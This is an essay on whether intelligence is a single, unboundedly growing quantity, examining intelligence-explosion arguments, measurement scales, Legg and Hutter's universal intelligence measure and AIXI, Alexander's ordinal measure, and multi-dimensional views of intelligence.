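# Is intelligence one quantity that can grow without limit? Multi-dimensional and embodied alternatives

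## What it means to treat intelligence as one growing quantity

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which machines improve machines, so machine intelligence grows rapidly and at an accelerating rate. People who forecast one usually speak of intelligence as a single quantity that developers can increase by spending more on computing power and research. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have challenged this view. Some treat a mind as a collection of separate abilities with no single correct way to add them up. Others hold that intelligence exists only relative to a body and its surroundings. Still others accept the single quantity but expect it to grow far more slowly than the resources spent on it.

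The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

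B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical but, without giving a calculation, thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the money.

The word "superintelligence" has largely replaced Good's term. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used it to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in a critique by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, similarly describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains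 of interest".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt Good's argument in steps. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will come, AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ soon after that, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

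### Four assumptions

Forecasts built on this argument tend to bundle together four assumptions:

1. Minds can be ranked on one line, from less intelligent to more.
2. The line has no nearby end.
3. Resources move a system along the line.
4. A higher position brings more power over the world.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject a linear ranking of systems by intelligence, but in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* they explain why forecasters need one. If systems can't be ranked this way, then whatever grows exponentially on a curve of intelligence against time is not intelligence. Chalmers openly assumes, for simplicity, that some measure gives every system an intelligence value, and he promises to consider how the argument might work without such a measure.

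Chalmers also accepts that physics sets limits, but he expects intelligence to grow well beyond the human level because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. Good's guess about double the cost is this kind of claim about resources, and so is any forecast that predicts future intelligence from a trend in computing power.

To defend the link between intelligence and power, Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book of the same title), argues from history that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) asks for more in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that anyone who predicts machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people should explain why intelligence in that sense would bring godlike powers. Human history is some evidence for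 the link, but it is a single case, in which brains worked together with hands, language and a growing population.

One can accept some of these assumptions and doubt the rest. Chess ratings, for example, place every player on a single scale, and more computing power has raised programs' ratings far above those of the human champions. But a program that gets better at chess gains no influence over anything outside the game.

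### Complete and partial rankings

In a total order, any two systems can be compared, and either one ranks above the other or they tie. Ranking people by height gives a total order, as does any scalar measure, which assigns each system a single number. In a partial order, some pairs can't be ranked.

Suppose system A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in conversation, system B scores 5 and 6, and system C scores 10 and 7. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. C dominates both A and B, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on how the abilities are weighted. Adding the scores puts A ahead of B, 12 to 11, while counting conversation double puts B ahead, 17 to 15. C comes first whatever positive weights the two abilities are given.

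Good and Bostrom both define their machines by something close to superiority to humans in every area, not by a total score. Bostrom's "practically every" allows a few exceptions. Bostrom therefore does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, since they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In the 2009 essay, as Edge published it, Bostrom uses "intelligence" for a range of capacities, including creativity and social intuition, so a believer in superintelligence need not think that intelligence is one faculty.

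The weights matter even before a machine reaches dominance. A system that outdoes every mathematician but fails at errands a child could run is neither above nor below a human in the partial order. Describing it as approaching human level, or as having just passed it, requires deciding how much each ability counts. Forecasters describe machines in these terms. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote passages in which Bostrom describes a machine that starts far below a human baseline, reaches approximate parity with it and continues past it. They argue that any weighting that produced such a scale would be arbitrary.

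Good's argument is less exposed to this objection than it looks. Its feedback depends on one ability, designing machines, so a ranking of machine designers is enough to start it. The wider conclusion, that people fall behind in everything, also requires a link between designing well and being intelligent in general. Thorstad disputes that link in Chalmers's version of the argument, which uses the computing pioneer Alan Turing as its example. Thorstad replies that Turing was far better at designing an intelligent system than many people of his time who surpassed him in intelligence. Thorstad concedes that Chalmers can replace "intelligence" with "design capacity" throughout, but the argument is then about an explosion in design capacity, not in general intelligence.

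### What the numbers on a scale mean

We can know that one system ranks above another without knowing how far above. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely their numbers can be changed without losing information. Three of his types are relevant here.

An ordinal scale records only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which numbers minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). The difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. On the Celsius scale, for example, an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as an object at 30. A ratio scale, such as kelvin or kilograms,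 has a true zero and only the unit is a convention, so "twice as much" has a meaning.

Stevens held that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales designed to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion require more than a ranking. A ranking is enough for AI+, which is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ compares the distance from human to machine with the distance from mouse to human, which makes sense on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one. Chalmers also imagines each machine producing a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and a percentage requires a ratio scale. So does the target that Thorstad reports from Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, a general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Stevens's classification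 of intelligence as ordinal in 1946 doesn't rule out such claims, but anyone who makes them should explain what scale they are using.

### Sublinear scaling and elasticity

Scaling is sublinear when doubling the resources less than doubles the capability, on a stated scale of capability. The simplest case is a power law:

capability = k × (resources)^a

Here k is a constant that depends on the units, and the exponent a determines how fast capability rises with resources. With an exponent of 0.5, capability grows as the square root of resources, so doubling the resources multiplies capability by about 1.4. With an exponent of 1, capability is proportional to resources. Above 1, the scaling is superlinear, and doubling the resources more than doubles capability.

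Economists call the same quantity an elasticity, the percentage rise in capability for a one per cent rise in a resource. In a power law the elasticity equals the exponent everywhere, so with an exponent of 0.5, one per cent more resources yields about half a per cent more capability. For other curves the elasticity varies from point to point. Because an elasticity compares percentages, it needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero. When water warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, its temperature rises by 100 per cent on the Celsius scale but by about 3.5 per cent in kelvin.

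Whether capability grows sublinearly with computing power depends on how one counts capability. Suppose everyone agrees on how to rank a series of AI systems, and each tenfold rise in computing power lifts a system by one rank. An analyst who counts each rank as 4 times the capability of the rank below will find sublinear growth, while one who counts it as 20 times will find superlinear growth.

| Computing power | Rank | Capability at 4 times per rank | Capability at 20 times per rank |
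|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 16 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 64 | 8,000 |

The exponent, which is the base-10 logarithm of the factor per rank, is about 0.6 for the first analyst and about 1.3 for the second. The first therefore finds sublinear scaling and the second superlinear, even though both have the same systems in the same order. Ranking these systems further could not settle the disagreement, because both columns already fit every ranking fact.

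The choice of scale also affects how real evidence is read. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows sublinearly in computing power, and cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power rose exponentially over time while performance rose only linearly. But the survey measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, which is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds by ten. Linear growth in Elo points therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

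Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a metric that grows exponentially. The odds of winning at chess would be one, but it does not help them much, because they need a scale on which a high number means something outside the game, such as the ability to design better machines. Thorstad makes the same point with hardware. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. One can define a scale on which they have, but it is then hard to explain why a gain of that size has not already had the consequences that forecasters expect from much smaller ones.

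Thorstad goes too far when he writes that if intelligence grows sublinearly in computing capacity, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in capacity. That holds for logarithmic returns, the pattern in the survey he cites, but under a sublinear power law, exponential growth in capacity still produces exponential growth in intelligence, at a slower rate. With an exponent of 0.5 and computing power that doubles every year, capability doubles every two years and grows about a thousandfold in twenty years.

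Many forecasts assume much faster growth. In the model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Such growth depends on improved machines contributing to further research. Determining whether this feedback outpaces diminishing returns requires growth equations, not just the exponent.

### Slowing down and stopping

A ceiling is a level that capability cannot pass, whatever the resources. Sublinear scaling does not imply a ceiling. Under the square-root law, a million times the resources still gives a thousand times the capability, and any target can be reached with enough resources.

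*Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), uses games to illustrate limits on intelligence. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player with an optimal strategy would be as intelligent as anything could be, and faster computers would not make it more intelligent. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. That search is infeasible in practice, so chess programs can approach the limit without reaching it.

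That difference matters when scores are relabelled. Suppose perfect chess scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Hutter replaces each score I with 1/(1 − I), giving 10, 100 and 1,000. The programs keep the same order, but their scores can now rise without limit. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible and doubts that the new one reflects any real explosion. Relabelling doesn't help in tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player already exists and no change of scale can produce a better one.

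Hutter also suggests that small gains near a ceiling could still matter. Among agents that are all close to optimal, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or holds power, as a split second can decide a race. If so, capability could level off while its consequences kept growing, and researchers would need a separate scale for how intelligence translates into power.

Bostrom notes that computing power cannot grow exponentially forever under known physics, because even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would gain volume only as the cube of time. This limits how fast resources can accumulate, but it does not determine how much intelligence each unit of resources would produce.

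Forecasts depend on how far away a ceiling is. Hutter and Shane Legg's measure of intelligence runs from zero to one, so it has a ceiling by definition. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top, but says he cannot rule it out.

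## Universal intelligence: a single score with a ceiling

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised the best-known formal measure that places every possible agent on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions from psychology and AI research and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed that definition as a formula.

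### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and chooses the next action. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
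- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can go up or down and earns a reward whenever its move differs from the previous one. The reward halves each round, which keeps the total below 1. Alternating earns the most reward, but an agent that cannot remember its last move will never find that pattern.

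A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence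 by decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them.

The weighted sum favors agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations.

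Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A practical test must therefore approximate the score, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. One approach is to generate random programs, treat each as an environment, and average the agent's results.

### AIXI and the upper bound

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each the weight 2^(−K). After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the observation well. It then considers every possible future sequence of actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI maximises the same weighted average that the formula measures, so no agent can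 score higher, though a specialist can still beat it in a particular environment. AIXI is incomputable, so real machines can only approach its score.

The weights add up to at most 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1, so no score can exceed 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) tighten the bounds with two extreme environments. "Heaven" gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and "hell" gives none. Both are computable and so have positive weight, which means heaven raises every agent's score above 0 and hell keeps it below 1.

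The two researchers also consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. On that scale, nothing can be twice as intelligent as a random agent. Chalmers's line of machines, each 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, would have to end after at most seven steps, even if the first machine acted at random.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of the formula. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They treat intelligence per unit of computing power as a separate quantity, whereas François Chollet, who proposed a rival measure, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

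The formula therefore doesn't specify how much computing power a given score requires. But a score that stays below 1 cannot keep doubling, so returns to resources on this scale must eventually become sublinear. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power to raise the score linearly. More sophisticated approximations exist, and nobody has shown that their computing needs grow as fast.

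### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure the length of every program on it. The choice of machine can change which of two agents ranks higher.

Suppose that only two environments matter, a maze with a complexity of 3 bits and a card game with a complexity of 10 bits. One agent earns the full reward of 1 in the maze and nothing in the card game, so it scores 2^(−3), or 0.125. A second agent does the reverse and scores 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A different reference machine might need only 3 bits for the card game and 10 bits for the maze, which would swap the two agents' scores.

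| Reference machine | Complexity of maze | Complexity of card game | Maze agent's score | Card agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 10 | 0.125 | about 0.001 |
| Replacement | 10 | 3 | about 0.001 | 0.125 |

The ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

Kolmogorov complexity has some protection against this, because any universal machine can simulate any other by first loading an interpreter. A change of machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program length. But 7 bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of 128, as they do here. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new reference machine can reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

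An agent that mastered both the maze and the card game would come first on either machine, because it dominates the other two agents. But no agent dominates another once every computable environment counts. Any two agents that behave differently choose different actions after some shared history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that leads both agents to that point, then gives one the full reward forever and the other nothing. They can build such an environment in favour of either agent, so any ranking over the full set of environments comes entirely from the weights.

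AIXI's behaviour also depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and design an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but never gives it reward again once it breaks the rule. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. An AIXI built on that machine assigns the environment a high probability, so it follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward for doing so. It never learns whether the threat is real, because it would have to break the rule to find out.

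In a game that rewards correct predictions of a string of bits, such an AIXI could stick to a rule that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than flipping a coin. More generally, an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

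A bad reference machine causes a pure predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the predictor sees the right answer after every guess. An agent that acts sees only the results of what it does. Adding deliberate exploration to AIXI helps, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), but Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't make the intelligence score any less dependent on the reference machine.

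Nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify contrived machines, which makes it hard to adopt the obvious remedy of banning them. Machines can mislead AIXI even if they are required to simulate some standard machine with a short interpreter. A 10-bit interpreter is enough for such a machine to make AIXI obey whenever the expected reward for obeying exceeds a thousandth of the maximum. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. The physicist Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. More recently, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offered only the partial answer that a class of machines with desirable properties for induction cannot allow arbitrary weights.

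The damaging examples are artificial, and they don't show that switching between reasonable reference machines would change whether a person scores higher than a worm. Legg and Hutter hope that simple reference machines mostly give similar rankings, and they may be right. But this has not been shown, so a forecaster who says that an AI system has passed the human level must first choose a reference machine. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett uses the same problem to argue that software has no intelligence apart from the body that runs it.

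Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, treat the score as formal support for the idea of a continuum of intelligence with AIXI at the end, rather than using it literally. They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

### Speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter asks what would grow if machines kept improving machines. The argument he finds most compelling comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory behind AIXI. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics would stop the process long before then. Even without that limit, the argument is about speed and gives no reason to think the programs make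 better decisions.

Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation, but they have less new information for each hour of thought. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality.

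Hutter concedes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. A chess program with a faster processor can search further ahead and choose better moves if its algorithm uses the extra speed well. Near a ceiling, though, more speed would improve decisions little. In Hutter's chess world, players who had reached perfect play could differ only in speed and in the information available to them. If people were also not far below the ceiling, they could record such minds and understand them by playing the recording in slow motion.

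Hutter doubts that people are so close to the top. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good reason for the sequence to end with us. Legg and Hutter were less sure in 2007 where people would fall on their scale. Much of the brain specialises in processing signals from human senses, so a person placed in an arbitrary computable environment might do no better than some learning algorithms.

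A bounded score could still leave enormous room above humans, because a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in ability. In the two-environment example, mastering the card game adds only about 0.001. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight below 10^(−30), and anything resembling a national economy would surely take many more bits. A general learner would improve in many complex environments at once, so its total gain could be much larger than any single weight, though nobody can compute how large. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in human terms rather than by score, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, but such a system would still fall short of AIXI.

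### Alexander's ordinal measure

The logician Samuel Alexander proposed a measure of intelligence with no top score and used it to argue against an intelligence explosion. The agents in Alexander (2019), *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, take no actions and earn no rewards. Each sits in an empty room and lists mathematical facts forever. Everything the agents know is true, and they know everything that follows logically from what they know.

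Alexander scores them with ordinals, which continue the count past all the finite numbers to ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Computer programs can stand for many of these ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only a program for 0 stands for 1. A program that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program is valid if everything it prints is valid, and it stands for the smallest ordinal above those of its outputs. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all those whose programs it knows to be valid.

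Alexander thinks that naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity and an eye for patterns, because each familiar method eventually reaches a limit. He also thinks that real-number scores would lead to a false conclusion about a master agent that designs an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If each agent scored at least 1 more than the last, the series would eventually overtake the master. With ordinals, the agents in the series can score 1, 2, 3 and so on while the master scores ω.

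The measure still ranks all agents in a single order, and Alexander concedes that true intelligence probably cannot be ranked that way. It also gives no useful meaning to "twice as intelligent", so it cannot show whether intelligence scales sublinearly with resources.

His main theorem concerns a parent machine that knows its child's code and knows that the child is truthful. From the code, the parent can write a program P that prints every program the child would ever declare valid. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is valid, and therefore that P is valid too. Since P stands for an ordinal larger than any the child can name, and the parent can name it, the parent is more intelligent. The parent only needs to reason about the child's code, since running it might be far too slow.

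Alexander argues that a machine that designs another on its own presumably knows the child's code and would want the child to be truthful. If so, the child must be less intelligent than its parent, and the grandchild less intelligent still. Intelligence here is measured in ordinals, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the line must end.

The argument assumes that a lone designer knows its creation's code and knows that the creation is truthful. The first assumption is fairly plausible. The second is much stronger than it sounds, because the designer must know in advance that every mathematical statement the creation will ever make is true, and testing is not enough to establish that.

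A lone machine can at least produce its equal in intelligence, because a truthful machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, the plainer restatement of his argument, Alexander (2020) accepts that such a machine can copy itself. But he argues that it cannot know the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself, which a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

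But the machine can write a program that prints every program the machine would declare valid. It can then build a child that has all its own knowledge plus the statement that this new program is valid. The statement is true because the machine is truthful, so the child is truthful too. The child can also name a larger ordinal than its parent can. A single machine has then designed a more intelligent one, by Alexander's own measure and with full knowledge of the code, though it can't prove that the design is sound. The child can do the same, so the sequence of machines need not end.

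Alexander's theorem is therefore better evidence of a limit on trust than of a limit on design. Other researchers had already met the same obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that a machine planning to rewrite its own code cannot affirm even that its present reasoning is sound, so requiring it to vouch for all its successor's judgements leads to difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats building a trustworthy successor more intelligent than its designer as a problem to solve, not as an impossibility. A machine that refused to build anything it could not prove truthful could not build a successor more intelligent than itself, but human engineers have never held themselves to that standard.

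Alexander suggests a way around the theorem. Two machines could each write half of a child machine's code without revealing it to the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not apply to either. But if a single ancestor had built both parents and could work out what they would produce, the child would still rank below that ancestor.

He also replies to the objection that a child, once created, might learn from the world. Someone could tell the parent everything the child has observed, he argues, and the theorem would apply again. But this compares the child with a better-informed parent, not with the parent that built it.

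Even where the theorem applies, it covers only what a machine could know about mathematics given unlimited time. Alexander grants that a child may work faster than its parent and solve practical problems better. Good's feedback loop requires only machines that are better at designing machines, and a child could be better at that than its parent even if it names smaller ordinals.

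## Can minds be ranked on one line?

Legg and Hutter's score and Samuel Alexander's ordinals both place every agent in a single order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they deny that a single order follows. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that nobody can list them, weight them and add up the results without making arbitrary choices.

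The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case to a popular audience in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay for *WIRED*. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans, and rejects both. Every living species, including bacteria, has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so none is "more evolved" than another. If intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and Kelly knows of no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability.

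Kelly's examples show that squirrels and people are each better at something, so their ranking depends on which abilities we count. This doesn't support his conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because in other pairs, one mind may still be clearly smarter than the other.

### Human level as a yardstick

Forecasters often mark one point on the line as "human level". Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this standard shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled.

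People revise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Chess once counted among the highest achievements of human intellect, but lost that status after computers mastered it. Taken alone, this is a weak objection to the linear model, since people can discover that they chose a bad test of intelligence without doubting that there is something to test.

The charge of being unprincipled is about using humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at human tasks such as spelling, so why not use them as the standard? People learn languages easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions, hold very little in working memory and do arithmetic slowly. A standard built around human strengths gives little weight to these weaknesses. It also assumes human surroundings, though most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar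 space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that marking down a self-driving car for being bad at chess is as unfair as a dolphin marking us down for being bad at echolocation.

A defender can answer that forecasters care about humans because humans currently run the world. That justifies comparing machines with people, but it doesn't explain how to compare a machine that is better than people at some things and worse at others. This problem of vagueness is the most serious of the three.

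### The choice of weights

Suppose three systems have the following scores on three abilities.

| System | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average with equal weights | Average with the third counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

A ranks ahead of B when all abilities have equal weight, but B moves ahead once the third ability counts for more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others. A mild disagreement about that ability's importance can therefore reverse their order. C dominates both, so it ranks first under any positive weights.

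Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that a formula could be more sophisticated than an average. It could, for example, lower a system's total for gross incompetence at an important task, however brilliant the system is at other tasks. They still expect the result to be arbitrary, because if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, some Model Y that is about as plausible will give a very different number.

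One answer is that the weights given to different abilities are no longer arbitrary once the ranking has a purpose. An airline hiring pilots has good reason to weight eyesight above poetry. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this, because they hold that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. But the airline's ranking would only show who is better suited to being a pilot.

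The weights also matter more when abilities grow unevenly. Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation, since households buy different things and no single basket of goods is the right one. But if every price doubles, every basket doubles in cost. Similarly, if all of a machine's abilities rose in the same way, forecasters could pick almost any weights and still agree on the trend.

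Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that abilities move together so neatly. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have many specific intellectual capacities instead of one all-purpose mechanism. For instance, recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. They also don't accept IQ tests as a shortcut. In people, a high score may go with a wider set of abilities. Language models can beat the human average on such tests, but that doesn't show they have those other abilities.

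### Strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for machines that far exceed people in some respects and fall far short in others. Her examples are chatbots from the generation of ChatGPT and Llama 2, which were trained on enormous amounts of text but struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on this by distinguishing "familiar" intelligence, which thinks or behaves like us, from "strange" intelligence, which has an unfamiliar pattern of abilities and failures. Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on who is judging. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either, because it did not evolve, has no biological needs and runs on a completely different architecture.

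Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that label the object in a picture. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no change, yet the program mislabels it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs never understood the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to real features of images that people can't see. On this reading, the program uses a different method from human vision and fails in different cases. Human vision also fails, as optical illusions show, and people don't generally treat those failures as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

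Neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can judge a system's overall intelligence from a single bizarre mistake or an excellent score on one kind of test.

A strange intelligence also doesn't have to become humanlike before it becomes dangerous or useful. Schneider warns that people who wait for a machine that behaves just like a person may be caught off guard by one that never does. The argument against ranking minds on one line is therefore no reason to expect slow progress.

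Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. This would make savant systems much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything. The classifiers are limited evidence for this prediction because they show that different methods produce different errors, but not that those errors must persist as the machines improve.

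### Superintelligence without a single scale

Believers in superintelligence can accept most of this argument. Good and Bostrom defined their machines as better than people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, and that definition doesn't require agreement on how much each task counts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent machines would probably wipe out humanity, say that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that more hardware will not always make a machine smarter, that more intelligence will not always bring more power, and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason for those plateaus to be near the human range. They point out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet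 there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees.

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains how a loose concept can still support comparisons. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is shorthand for many separate claims about lifting, grip, boxing and wrestling, which are almost certainly either all true or all false. Whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, since each might win at something. "Strength" is still a useful concept because different kinds of strength are correlated. Intellectual abilities are correlated too. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands.

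Correlation between abilities makes dominance plausible. If abilities were unrelated, one system would have a 1 in 8 chance of beating another on all of three abilities, and about a one in a million chance on all of twenty. Scott Alexander's disagreement with Chilson and Schwitzgebel depends on whether the correlations found in people also hold in machines. Some of the causes Alexander lists for the human correlations, such as schooling and good health, clearly don't apply to machines. He expects machine abilities to be correlated anyway, because larger neural networks with more training data tend to improve at a wide range of tasks at once. GPT-4, for example, beat GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. Researchers have since used factor analysis to examine whether this pattern holds across many systems and tests.

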